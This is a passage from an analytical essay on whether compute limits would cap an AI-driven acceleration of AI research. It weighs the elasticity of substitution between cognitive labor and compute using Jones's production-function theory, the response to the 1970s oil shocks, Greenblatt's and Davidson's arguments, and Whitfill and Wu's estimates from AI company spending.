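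Davidson put more weight on laboratories' ability to change their experiments. A washing-machine factory has to make full-sized washing machines, but a laboratory wants information, and a small training run may supply much of what a large one would. Better software would also increase the number of such runs, which the sceptics treat as fixed. The factory evidence does not count against this argument, because factories do not have the same choice. But laboratories benefit only if small experiments remain a good guide to large models. Sceptics can reply that progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, which more efficient software does not increase.

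Davidson's last objection was that there are several routes to better AI, and a laboratory can follow whichever depends least on compute. Oberfield and Raval's formula can illustrate this. Suppose σ is only 0.4 within every research project, but projects differ a lot in how much compute they need (χ = 0.3), and progress on one project is a good substitute for progress on another (ε = 3). The laboratory's overall σ would then be 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 3, or about 1.2. These values are invented, but the example shows that complementarity can be strong within projects without being strong for the laboratory as a whole.

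The effect may not last through an explosion. As AI labor becomes abundant, compute dominates the cost of every project that needs it. Compute's share of costs then becomes similar across these projects, χ shrinks towards zero, and the laboratory's σ falls back towards 0.4. The laboratory avoids the ceiling only if some kind of useful work needs practically no compute. Davidson suggested that a laboratory might achieve a lot through scaffolding, but it still has to run a model to test whether its scaffolding works.

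## Short-run and long-run substitution, and whether laboratories would adapt

Inputs usually look harder to substitute over a year than over several decades. A bakery whose ovens each need two workers gains little from adding a third worker per oven, because the ovens fix the mix of labor and capital. Over time, the owner can buy different ovens, or somebody can invent them. Davidson's case against the compute objection relies heavily on this difference. In his note for Forethought, he claimed that long-run estimates of ρ tend to be higher than short-run ones and that Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) describes long-run growth well. He also argued that a laboratory full of AI researchers could make these long-run adjustments very quickly.

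### Choosing among techniques

Consider a hypothetical laboratory with 100 racks of chips and 100 researchers, where one researcher using one rack for a week produces one finding. If it hires 1,500 more researchers, they have no racks to work on, and it still produces 100 findings a week. Then someone develops a second method, in which four researchers plan each experiment so carefully that it needs only a quarter of a rack. The same 1,600 researchers can now produce 400 findings a week.

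| Researchers (with 100 racks) | Findings, old method only | Findings, both methods available | Cobb-Douglas with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 400 | 100 | 160 | 200 |
| 1,600 | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| 6,400 | 100 | 400 | 800 |

An economist who studied the laboratory when it had only the old method would estimate σ to be zero. With both methods, output matches the Cobb-Douglas column at 100 and 1,600 researchers and falls a little short in between. But output can't exceed 400 findings without a third method that uses even more thought and even less compute, so substitution stays strong only as long as new methods keep appearing.

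The account Davidson cites comes from *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions* (2003) by the growth economist Charles Jones. Jones wanted to reconcile growth theory with the data. American income per head had grown at a steady rate for 125 years while computers and other equipment kept getting cheaper. In standard growth theory, both can continue indefinitely only if σ between capital and labor is exactly 1. Yet most measurements put σ below 1, and capital's share of income, which stays constant when σ is 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), had moved a good deal. In American agriculture it rose from about 25% in 1960 to about 42% in 1996.

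Jones proposed that the measurements reflect the short run, whereas steady growth depends on the long run. He treated each production technique as an idea that suits a particular amount of capital per worker and works badly at other amounts. In the starkest version, technique i produces

Y = min(bᵢK, aᵢL)

where K is capital, L is labor, aᵢ is the most that each worker can produce with the technique, and bᵢ is the most that each unit of capital can produce. Whichever input runs out first determines output, so σ is zero for any single technique. Researchers discover techniques at random, and the economy uses whichever one yields most from the capital and labor it has.

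The long-run elasticity then depends on how easily researchers can find techniques for other mixes of inputs. Jones assumed that the a's and b's follow Pareto distributions, so for any given standard, the same fraction of the techniques that beat it are at least twice as good. This gives long-run production the defining property of Cobb-Douglas, that a further 1% saving of capital always requires about the same percentage of extra labor, however much capital the economy has already saved.

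Jones checked the result by simulation. With 300 random techniques, his formula predicted that 1% more capital per worker would raise output per worker by about 0.333%, and the best techniques gave 0.336%. He then simulated 100 years of an economy in which researchers discovered nearly a million techniques, each with a σ of 0.5. Output per worker grew by 1.92% a year, against 2% in theory. Capital's share of income drifted down while the economy kept a technique and jumped up when it switched, so σ measured between two switches would have shown capital and labor to be gross complements.

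The published version, *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (Jones, 2005), keeps the Pareto assumption and the Cobb-Douglas result. Both versions draw a and b independently, so whether a technique saves capital doesn't affect how likely it is to save labor. Jakub Growiec's *A new class of production functions* allows a and b to be related. The long-run elasticity can then differ from 1, and under some conditions it exceeds 1.

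Jones gives a reason to expect σ near 1 in the long run, but he does not measure it. Estimates meant to capture the long run, such as those of Knoblach and colleagues, are lower. They may miss part of the substitution Jones describes, because economists who estimate σ usually try to remove the effects of changing technology, and in Jones's account new technology is how long-run substitution happens.

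### Energy use after the oil shocks

Fuel offers a well-measured case of the gap between short-run and long-run substitution. *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2019) uses annual US data on output, capital, labor and fossil fuel from 1949 to about 2010. It combines a single bundle of capital and labor with fuel in a CES function. In the model, fuel-saving technology improves separately from technology that saves capital and labor.

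When oil prices jumped in the 1970s, fuel's share of output rose almost in step with the price, so firms must have kept using nearly as much fuel per unit of output. Hassler and colleagues estimated the elasticity of substitution within a year at about 0.05 with one statistical method and 0.005 with another. At 0.05, doubling the fuel price would lead firms to use only about 3% less fuel per unit of capital and labor that year.

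If firms can hardly substitute within a year, lasting changes in fuel use must come from better technology, so Hassler and colleagues could work out from the data how that technology improved. Fuel-saving technology improved by 0.1% a year from 1949 to 1973 and by 2.54% a year from 1973 to 2009. The later rate compounds to about a 2.5-fold improvement over the 36 years.

A forecaster in 1973 could have made the same calculation about fuel that sceptics make about compute. With the short-run elasticity of 0.05 and a 5% weight on fuel, the CES formula implies that output could never rise by more than about a fifth without more fuel. But by Hassler and colleagues' figures, American output per unit of fossil fuel rose roughly 2.5-fold by 2009. This strongly supports Davidson's view that short-run elasticities are a poor basis for forecasts.

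Hassler and colleagues projected that fuel's share of income would eventually settle at about 7%, or about 14% on a different reading of the data. Without research into saving fuel, it would climb towards 100%. In one simple case of their model, firms' choice between the two technologies turns the short-run function into exactly Cobb-Douglas. The study was published in 2021 with the same main conclusion, that fuel and other inputs are much easier to substitute in the long run.

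Nobody observes fuel-saving technology directly, and the calculation depends on the form of the production function. A shift from manufacturing to services could look like an improvement in fuel-saving technology, although Hassler and colleagues found a similar, less sharp change within manufacturing alone. The technology that saves capital and labor improved more slowly after 1973, apparently because research effort had moved to fuel. This tradeoff would matter less to a laboratory with millions of AI researchers, because it could pursue both kinds of savings.

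Adjustment also takes time. Casey (2024), in *Energy Efficiency and Directed Technical Change*, found that a Cobb-Douglas function overstates how much a given path of energy taxes would reduce total energy use. A function that describes the long run well can overstate how much adjustment happens in earlier years.

### How a laboratory might redesign its research

Davidson expects a laboratory to go through the same two stages. If millions of AI researchers arrived at once, progress would speed up only modestly at first, as the sceptics argue, because the laboratory would have far more thought but no more chips. The AI researchers would then rebuild the whole research process around abundant thought. They would think so fast that this might take "days or weeks" rather than years or decades, and an outside observer might hardly notice the first stage. Davidson concludes only that values of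 ρ just below 0 deserve to be taken as seriously as the lower values economists have estimated.

Much of the redesign would involve getting more information out of each chip. Early stopping is the simplest example. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 equally large experiments, and 90 are plainly failing after a tenth of their running time. Stopping those 90 at that point would cut the compute used from 100 experiments' worth to 19, so the laboratory could run about five times as many experiments with the same compute. An AI researcher could watch every run continuously, which human staff don't have time to do.

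Laboratories could also save compute by running smaller experiments. Researchers can train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and predict how a large model would behave. Better extrapolation would let them start from smaller models. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) reported that extrapolation from very small scales is already possible and that further research could plausibly improve it. They also warned that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, and called the evidence on compute bottlenecks "mixed". Their co-authors included Davidson, Eth and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

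Davidson also expects AI researchers to design better experiments, optimise every part of the software that runs them, and come up with better ideas for algorithms before using any compute to test them. Laboratories can rely less on large experiments by improving scaffolding, which does not require training a new model, or by using a data flywheel, in which a model's use generates data that help train its successor.

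Davidson came to reject low ceilings after thinking through these possibilities and discussing them with AI researchers. He found a maximum speed below 10 times today's pace implausible and one below 30 "kinda implausible". Erdil and Barnett's elasticity, with equal weights, gives a ceiling of about 6, and using a fifth as much compute per experiment would raise it to about 30 with no change in σ. In the example above, early stopping alone saves that much. But laboratories already stop many failing runs, and the high price of chips has given them strong reason to look for other savings. How much more compute they could save is an empirical question, and Davidson himself suggested that a sceptic could accept and defend a low maximum speed.

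A one-off saving in compute, however large, raises the ceiling without removing it, and the sceptics already allow for some savings of this kind. Jones's mechanism would remove the ceiling only if researchers kept finding methods that use less compute.

Davidson also used a thought experiment to argue that no ceiling can be absolute. An infinite number of AI researchers could do the mathematics of a neural network in their heads, and so simulate any experiment by reasoning alone. Cognitive labor would then replace compute completely, which the CES formula rules out when ρ is below 0. He thought the idea probably came from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and called it a toy example that would be infeasible in practice.

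The point about the formula is fair, but it has little bearing on a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, because its AI researchers also run on chips. A model that performs a trillion operations for each word it writes, and needs ten words to work out one multiplication, would use ten trillion operations to get a result that a chip could get with one. The laboratory would run out of compute for the reasoning long before reasoning could replace experiments in this way.

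### One route or every route

Davidson described the CES formula as a "weakest link" model, because with ρ below 0 a shortage of one input holds back total output. He preferred a "strongest link" model, in which each route to better AI has its own ρ and a laboratory needs only the most favourable route to work. On this view, compute would block an explosion only if it blocked every route.

Mathematically, the pace of progress becomes the largest of several functions, one for each line of work. Suppose a laboratory's main line of work has equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, so it can never exceed about 6 times today's pace. Suppose a neglected line would improve AI at only a tenth of today's pace, but its pace grows with the square root of labor and has no ceiling. With 100 times today's labor, the main line is still almost four times as fast as the neglected one. They are level at about 2,600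 times today's labor, and at 100,000 times the neglected line runs at 32 times today's pace while the main line is still below 6. Data from a present-day laboratory would contain almost no evidence of the neglected line, though it eventually becomes the main source of progress.

The same example shows why a favourable ρ is not enough. If the neglected line started at a thousandth of today's pace, it would need tens of millions of times today's labor to overtake. A route can also run out for reasons unrelated to compute, since better code around a model may improve its performance only so far. A sceptic could reply that the routes are complements. Better scaffolding may be worth little without a better model, and a better model may need both new algorithms and new data. In that case, the slowest route would limit overall progress, even if labor could substitute for compute within each one.

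### Objections to the adaptation argument

No sceptic seems to have directly answered Davidson's argument from Jones. Erdil and Barnett published their newsletter before Davidson made the argument, and later papers concentrated on measuring σ or on near-frontier experiments. Still, the economics Davidson relies on raises several difficulties for him.

The most serious problem is that finding new research methods may itself take experiments. In his long simulation, Jones lets the number of known techniques grow by 10% a year, whatever happens to capital. In Hassler and colleagues' model, a fixed pool of researchers finds ways to save fuel without using any. That is reasonable for fuel, since an engineer can design a more efficient engine without burning much of the oil it will save. But to learn whether it can trust an experiment a thousand times smaller, a laboratory has to compare it with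 large ones, which uses the chips it is trying to save.

Jones's formulas suggest how much searching an escape might take. If capital is frozen and labor is unlimited, output depends only on the most capital-saving technique found so far, so even his economy has a ceiling at any given moment. With the values he used in the long simulation, raising that ceiling tenfold takes about 300 times as many techniques. He chose those values for a whole economy, and the figure for AI research could be very different. A shortage of compute will slow the search if every candidate needs a training run, but the search could be fast if researchers can reject most candidates by thinking or by going back to old results. For example, a laboratory could test a rule for early stopping on the records of finished runs, using almost no compute.

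The long-run record also comes from economies in which capital per worker was growing. It rises throughout Jones's long simulation, as it did in the countries whose growth he wanted to explain, and firms there looked for techniques that used more machines per worker. A software intelligence explosion would need techniques that use thousands of times more cognitive labor per chip. Jones's mathematics works equally well in that direction. Firms in his simulation keep discovering capital-saving techniques that they have no reason to use, so some would be available if capital suddenly became scarce. But this result depends on the distribution of ideas he assumed, and no country has ever multiplied its workforce a thousandfold while keeping the same machines. The fuel case is closer, since a scarce input forced the change, but fuel accounted for only a few percent of output, whereas compute accounts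 for perhaps half to two-thirds of the cost of AI research.

Decades of adjustment may not shrink to weeks, either. Some of the delay in an ordinary economy would disappear. Firms keep running fuel-hungry plants until they wear out, but a laboratory can replace its code in an afternoon, and AI researchers who think quickly would invent new methods sooner. Training runs are harder to speed up. Chan and colleagues note that these can take three months or more, so a laboratory could complete at most four such runs in sequence each year. They suggest ways around this, such as repeatedly improving an existing model after its initial training, but say it is unclear how far these can go. Davidson later acknowledged to readers that progress could still stall if experiments have to run in sequence and cannot be sped up past a certain point. Redesigning research would probably involve many such sequences,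 because each new method has to be shown to work before others can build on it. "Days or weeks" is therefore best read as a guess about how fast AI researchers could think, with little evidence about how fast they could run experiments.

Even if laboratories adapted completely, adding researchers without adding compute would still bring diminishing returns under Cobb-Douglas. With equal weights, 16 times as many researchers would produce only 4 times as many findings. Davidson did not claim that the adaptation would be complete. He and Eth had assumed a ρ of 0 in their report, and in his note he called that value "likely a bit too high".

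## What the history of AI research says about labor and compute

Factories and oil shocks are only analogies for an AI lab with a fixed stock of chips. Both sides have also tried to draw conclusions about σ from the history of AI research itself. They usually start in 2012 with AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current boom in deep learning. The numbers of researchers and chips have both grown since then, but the number of chips has grown far more, so the ratio of chips to researchers has changed much more than the ratio of inputs did in any of the manufacturing data.

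### Fast compute and fast software

Erdil and Barnett's main historical evidence, in their newsletter for Epoch AI, was that experimental compute grew faster and software improved faster in AI than in other kinds of software. This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because if they had compared five kinds of software and the two rankings were unrelated, the same kind would rank first in both one time in five.

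Progress can also attract compute, because investors buy chips for a field that is moving quickly. A third factor may drive both progress and compute. One candidate is competition between companies or countries, which the language-model researcher Nathan Lambert thought was probably the biggest driver of progress in 2025 (*State of play of AI progress*, Interconnects, 2025). Competition would plausibly raise spending on both chips and researchers.

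Proving that compute speeds up AI progress would not be enough to determine σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, because extra compute speeds up research both at σ = 0.7 and in the Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1). The two cases differ in how much additional researchers achieve when compute is held fixed, which is hard to observe because leading laboratories have been adding compute every year.

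Lambert nevertheless concluded from the same pattern that progress is "too correlated with increased compute" for a self-sustaining loop to be believable. He added that if a little more research compute brought very rapid progress, companies would prioritize research over serving customers, so a falling research share would suggest modest returns. A reader replied that today's spending is some evidence about today's returns, but that returns could be quite different once AI systems do the research.

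Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to work out how much of past progress came from labor and how much from compute. He estimated that compute was growing about fourfold a year and effective labor about 1.6-fold, while software improved three- to fourfold. He gave compute a weight of 0.4, because he guessed that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly. On these figures, compute supplied about two-thirds of the growth in research input. This result depends on his guess about the slowdown, and the Cobb-Douglas form he used already assumes that σ is 1.

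Rising compute may also have helped in a way that counting experiments misses. In a comment written before his report with Eth, Davidson pointed out that each increase in hardware let researchers look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, where nobody had searched before. Some of these algorithms were probably easy to find. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would not reach new scales, so past returns to research may overstate future ones even if σ is 1.

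Erdil and Barnett also argued from history that decades of automated programming had not sharply accelerated science. This is hard to interpret because ideas also get harder to find. If better tools doubled researchers' output while discoveries became twice as hard, progress would look steady, and an observer might conclude that the tools had hardly mattered.

### Greenblatt's objection

Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was also the reader who invented Bob, the lone slow researcher with all of today's chips. In his comment on the forum copy of Forethought's note, he wrote that experiment compute had grown by about eight orders of magnitude over 13 years, while the number of people working on leading AI systems had grown by three or perhaps four. He put the growth in effective labor at about two orders of magnitude, after allowing for the workers'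 lower average quality and the limits of working in parallel.

If compute and labor were strong complements, adding more of the one that grew faster should by now help very little. The table shows how strong this effect is. It gives the weight compute must have had in 2012 if the two inputs have equal weights today, calculated from the CES formula and Greenblatt's estimates.

| ρ | Compute per researcher up 10,000-fold | Compute per unit of effective labor up 1,000,000-fold |
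|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 97.5% | 99.6% |
| −0.2 | 86% | 94% |
| −0.1 | 72% | 80% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

At ρ = −0.4, the value closest to the manufacturing estimate, doubling the number of AI researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by less than 2%. Greenblatt acknowledged that a sceptic could accept this result and argue that compute was the only real constraint in AlexNet's day, but he doubted that claim. Assuming instead that labor and compute had equal weights in 2012 implies that extra chips would add almost nothing today, yet researchers keep asking for them.

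By the same numbers, if ρ were −0.4, companies that divided their research budgets sensibly would have cut compute's share from almost everything to about half. Greenblatt thought a falling share plainly contradicted what had happened as chips got cheaper.

He also argued from the recent past. Three or four years earlier, laboratories had roughly a hundredth of their 2025 compute, and he thought it obvious that more researchers would still have sped them up, so progress must have been below its ceiling. In the CES formula, the ceiling rises in proportion to compute, which made it about 100 times higher by 2025. He concluded that extra labor should now be able to speed progress up more than 100-fold. The argument is weaker if Y stands for research effort, as it does in Whitfill and Wu's model. A steady pace then needs more and more effort as ideas get harder to find, and that extra effort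 would have used up part of the room under the higher ceiling.

Davidson already thought that ρ in the simple formula was probably above −0.2, and the objection made him more inclined to think so. The calculation gives no particular reason to choose −0.2, though. Even at that value, labor's weight in 2012 is only 6 to 14%, which seems low for a period when a few good ideas transformed the field.

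Davidson found the examples of Bob and the laboratory that has only an abacus less convincing. He replied that one input might really be a hard bottleneck in each of those worlds, so nobody there could sensibly start from equal weights.

### What prices add

Another reply, evidently from Whitfill or Wu, pointed out a gap in Greenblatt's reasoning. Compute has become much cheaper while researchers' pay has risen. Unless two inputs are perfect complements, companies will buy relatively more of the one that gets cheaper, so compute per researcher should have risen even if σ is well below 1. Estimating σ requires comparing the change in compute per researcher with the change in relative prices.

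If a company minimises its costs, its ratio of compute to labor is proportional to the price of labor relative to compute, raised to the power σ. If compute becomes 100 times cheaper relative to labor, a company with σ at 0.7 will use about 25 times as much compute per researcher, and its ratio of compute spending to wages will fall to a quarter of its previous level. With σ at 1, it will use 100 times as much compute per researcher, and the spending ratio will stay the same. With σ at 1.3, it will use about 400 times as much, and the spending ratio will quadruple.

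A rough version of this test still favors Greenblatt. The forum post *On AI and Compute* uses the rule that generally available computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months, which comes to a 90- to 400-fold increase over 13 years. Assuming researchers' pay also rose fivefold, compute became about 450 to 2,000 times cheaper relative to labor. By Greenblatt's count, compute per researcher rose 10,000- to 100,000-fold, which implies a σ of about 1.2 to 1.9. Chips designed for AI may have improved faster than the general rule, but σ would be below 1 only if compute had become more than 10,000 times cheaper relative to labor.

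So the reply was right that quantities alone prove little, but the prices do not clearly support the sceptics. Companies may have bought more compute per researcher because it got cheaper, or because something else made it more useful, and economists who study factories face the same difficulty in separating the two causes. Once researchers learned that larger models reliably perform better, companies had a reason to buy more chips even if prices did not fall. A calculation that ignores this will overstate σ. Whitfill and Wu ran the comparison properly, using spending data from four companies.

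The thread also contains two defenses of a low σ against the historical record. The first is that tools have made researchers more productive, so effective labor has grown as fast as compute even though headcount has not. Tools would have to make up a gap of four or five orders of magnitude, and better laptops and software libraries seem unlikely to have done that. The second is that parallel work has diminishing returns, which differ between the two inputs. The thread's worked example has compute growing at 10% a year and labor at 5%, but it takes the square root of labor, which would widen the gap. The argument works if the discount applies to compute instead. If a thousand simultaneous experiments partly repeat one another, so that effective compute grows as the square root of raw compute, then eight orders of magnitude of compute growth become four, and the two inputs have grown about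 equally.

### Counting near-frontier experiments

Davidson himself supplied a better defence of the sceptical view. The scarce input, on this account, is the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run. If each uses 1% of the compute of the largest training run, that number is

E = 100 × C_research / C_frontier

where C_research is the compute available for experiments and C_frontier is the compute for the largest training run. Davidson's own version puts the laboratory's total compute on top, which makes no difference as long as research takes a constant share. A laboratory whose research compute equals ten frontier runs can do 1,000 such experiments. If it multiplies its chips by a hundred and its largest model by a hundred, it can still do only 1,000.

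If E replaces raw compute, Greenblatt's eight orders of magnitude disappear. Davidson guessed that over the previous decade E had shrunk slightly, or perhaps stayed level, while effective labor had grown by about one order of magnitude. If the weights are equal today and ρ is −0.4, the weight on experiments rose from about 28% to 50% over the decade. Davidson thought it "roughly realistic" that compute had become more of a bottleneck without becoming a complete one. This also explains the budgets, because a company must spend more and more on chips just to keep E constant.

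Yet Davidson had argued against counting experiments this way in the Forethought note itself. He wrote that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run had fallen significantly over ten years, because training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. He concluded that the sceptics' reply "proves too much", because software progress should have slowed if these experiments were the bottleneck, and it had not.

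That conclusion holds against the view that near-frontier experiments alone set the pace, but not against the CES version he later described. With ρ = −0.4, equal weights today and ten times the effective labor of a decade ago, research effort has grown about fourfold if the number of experiments stayed level, and about 2.6-fold if it fell to a tenth. Effort rises in either case because labor was the scarcer input at the start and grew tenfold. Progress could still have slowed if ideas became harder to find faster than effort grew, but a falling number of experiments does not by itself imply a slowdown.

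One reader pointed out that the number of experiments a company can run at a given fraction of its full training run may not have fallen. If OpenAI's spending on training a model rose from $1 million to $100 million, it could still spend half of its training budget on 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the size of the full run. The reader granted that the number might have fallen across the whole field, and that organisations now share less of what they learn. Davidson replied that laboratories had probably scaled up their largest runs faster than their supply of compute. He thought the biggest runs of 2015 would have taken far less than 10% of OpenAI's compute, and that this was no longer true by 2025, though he was not confident about this.

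Which count matters depends on how freely laboratories share their results. When they published most of their methods, each could learn from experiments anywhere, so the worldwide count was the right one. If they now keep their findings to themselves, a company's progress depends mainly on its own experiments, and the worldwide count could have fallen steeply without any laboratory noticing a shortage.

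Early figures suggest that the world's supply of compute fell relative to what the largest AI projects used, at least in the first years. OpenAI's *On AI and Compute* found that the compute used in the largest projects had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. AlphaZero, the game-playing program that DeepMind presented in 2017, used tens of thousands of times as much compute as AlexNet, while a fixed budget would have bought at most about ten times more by then. Growing budgets increased the total supply further, but probably not by enough to keep up. The worldwide supply is also a poor measure of what leading laboratories could use. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

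Evidence on individual companies starts much later. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or 10%, went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. Even if a single run had used the whole $500 million, the remaining $4.5 billion would have covered 900 experiments at 1% of its size. The real number was probably much smaller, since much of that compute went to other things. Epoch AI later reported that other laboratories also spent more on experiments than on final runs.

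The number of near-frontier experiments may have risen recently. OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each full generation of its GPT models, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Meanwhile, research compute grew relative to the size of training runs. Epoch AI warned that its spending figures are quite uncertain because they rest on press reports of OpenAI's projections, and it expected training runs to start growing again. So for OpenAI, a decade-long decline in near-frontier experiments looks less certain than Davidson's note suggests. A rise also would not show whether experiments were a bottleneck, because researchers and their AI tools were increasing at the same time.

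When Davidson earlier estimated the returns to research, r, he had to allow for the growth in compute that accompanied past progress. He lowered his estimate only modestly, from about 4 to about 3, partly because rising compute had not increased the number of near-frontier experiments. If that number stayed flat while progress continued, researchers deserve more of the credit, and extra cognitive labor looks more valuable. A sceptic can argue from the same flat count that labor has been catching up with a fixed stock of experiments and will soon have little left to add. The record covers one order of magnitude of growth in effective labor, which is too little to distinguish the two readings easily.

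### The company staffed by slow aliens

Greenblatt's last thought experiment does not depend on how one counts compute. He imagined a company with all of OpenAI's resources, staffed by aliens whose brains work ten times more slowly than ours and whose best researcher is only about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He thought this company might progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If so, he argued, a company whose employees all think ten times faster than humans and match the best researcher should progress perhaps ten times faster than OpenAI, or more, because it would be strange if the benefits of better researchers ran out at exactly the level of the people OpenAI employs.

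Davidson thought this was probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version of the sceptical case. On that version, compute should not constrain the aliens at all, because they could not write code fast enough to use the chips they have. He first answered that we know we are not in the aliens' position, since human researchers do ask for more compute. On this answer, it might be an odd coincidence that labor helps up to our level and not much beyond, but the demand for chips would confirm it.

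Davidson then conceded that the model's description of the aliens, to whom extra compute would be useless, was implausible. They could use extra chips to run automated searches through possible model designs, or to run every experiment at a larger scale. Evolution produced intelligence with almost no cognitive labor and an immense amount of trial and error. If more compute would help even the aliens, cognitive labor and experiments are better substitutes than a low ρ implies. Davidson did not call this argument devastating, because a sceptic can still insist that more compute would not help them.

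The inference from slow aliens to fast AI researchers is less secure than Greenblatt's symmetry suggests. With equal weights on labor and compute and ρ = −0.4, cutting labor to a hundredth makes progress about 25 times slower, but multiplying it by a hundred makes progress only about 4 times faster. The slowdown and speedup are equal only in the Cobb-Douglas case, where both are 10 times. A sceptic can therefore agree that the alien company would be much slower and still expect a small gain from automation.

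A company picks its spending so that researchers and chips are both worth paying for, which tends to place it near the point where the curve bends, whatever its employees are like. An alien company free to choose its mix would hire more aliens and buy fewer chips. This explains a bend near today's mix of inputs better than Davidson's appeal to coincidence does, although it assumes that companies have roughly the right mix.

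Greenblatt published a fuller version, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, with Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. It compares three imaginary companies. SlowCorp has fewer researchers than a real laboratory and far less time, but the same total compute. NormalCorp resembles a present-day laboratory. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human and 50 times faster. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that the speed-up from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should be at least about as large as the one from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, roughly tenfold, with 20-fold as the best guess.

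A commenter objected that SlowCorp has two separate handicaps: it has fewer resources, and its field's methods suit a much higher ratio of labor to compute. AutomatedCorp would have more resources, but it would share the second handicap because today's methods don't suit its ratio either, although its researchers would have ample time to devise new ones. A fair comparison would therefore use a SlowCorp that had already adapted to its situation. That company wouldn't be as far behind NormalCorp, which lowers the estimated speed-up.

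Greenblatt saw one way to reconcile a low ceiling on the gains from labor with the historical record. In an asymmetric model, extra compute always speeds up progress, while labor multiplies that progress only up to a cap that hardly depends on compute. This fits the history, in which compute grew by eight orders of magnitude and remained useful. It also implies that if a laboratory scaled up chips and researchers together, adding researchers would eventually stop helping, which Greenblatt found "a bit wild". Davidson did not find this wild, because training runs grow along with compute and an experiment a billionth of their size may teach researchers nothing, so beyond some point nobody could design a better one. But he doubted that this limit would matter before progress was ten times faster than today. Greenblatt answered that if computers also ran each experiment faster, researchers would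 have to respond faster to keep the computers busy, so better labor would still help.

The historical argument leaves untouched the bottleneck that arises if experiments have to run in sequence. Davidson sketched it as

progress per week = log(1000 + L^0.5 × E^0.5)

where L is labor. The formula is very pessimistic. Starting from its baseline, doubling the pace takes a combined research input of about a million, and a tenfold pace takes about 10^30. It also yields steady progress with no researchers at all, so it can only be a sketch. Davidson rejected it for other reasons. Applied to other sciences, it would mean that expanding research becomes pointless beyond a certain size, which he said had never happened. And the constant has to be chosen with care, so that going from the aliens to today's OpenAI brings a large gain and going from OpenAI to superintelligence brings a small one. Still,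 he expected a bottleneck of this kind to matter to some extent.

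## Estimates from the spending of AI companies

Greenblatt's argument from history compared amounts of compute and labor, and a rough adjustment for prices was inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu made the comparison company by company, using yearly figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got two estimates, one far above 1 and one close to 0.

### From budgets to an elasticity

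Whitfill and Wu assume that each company decides how much research it wants and then buys the cheapest mix of staff and research compute that will deliver it. The rule that applied to Greenblatt's figures then applies here too: the ratio of compute to labor is proportional to relative pay raised to the power σ. In logarithms, this becomes

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where K is research compute, L is the number of staff, w is average pay and p is the price of compute. A graph of ln(K/L) against ln(w/p) should therefore be a straight line with slope σ, which a regression can estimate.

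The regression gives each company its own constant, so the estimate comes from changes within each company over time, not from lasting differences between companies such as DeepMind and DeepSeek. Whitfill and Wu also assume that AI systems did none of the research labor before 2025. They considered this assumption safe up to 2023 and borderline for 2024.

Their other version counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The price of such an experiment rises in proportion both to the price of compute and to the size of the training runs. The equation becomes

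ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant

where T is the compute the company uses to train its models. In practice the only change is that training compute joins the regression as a second explanatory variable.

### Where the figures come from

The staff numbers come from PitchBook, which sells business data. They cover all employees because PitchBook does not separate researchers from sales staff, but this does not distort the results if researchers' share of the total stayed constant. Whitfill and Wu calculated average pay from the total staff spending in DeepMind's accounts for 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018. For other years and companies, they estimated pay from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, assuming that salary makes up 40% of total pay. For the price of compute, they used the rental price per unit of computation of the chips each company was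 probably using.

For training compute, they used Epoch AI's database of notable models and added up the compute behind all the models each company released in a year. If a company released nothing major, they repeated its figure from the previous year. They had no such record of research compute, so they relied on a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. They call this a significant limitation and the coarsest of their variables.

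The main regressions use 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, but the date ranges in the paper add up to only 25.

### Two estimates of σ

The table shows the main estimates and the checks that Whitfill and Wu ran, with standard errors in brackets.

| Sample or method | Observations | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
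| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to isolate pay differences | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

A σ of 2.58 would make labor and compute strong substitutes. The model does not allow a negative σ, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

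These standard errors don't account for errors in the data. Whitfill and Wu also simulated random errors in each variable, based on how unsure they were of it. This roughly doubled the main standard errors, to 0.66 for raw compute and 0.42 for experiments. The 95% intervals then run from about 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute and from about −0.9 to 0.7 for experiments. Neither interval includes 1, and the upper end for experiments is about the same as the manufacturing figure that Erdil and Barnett used.

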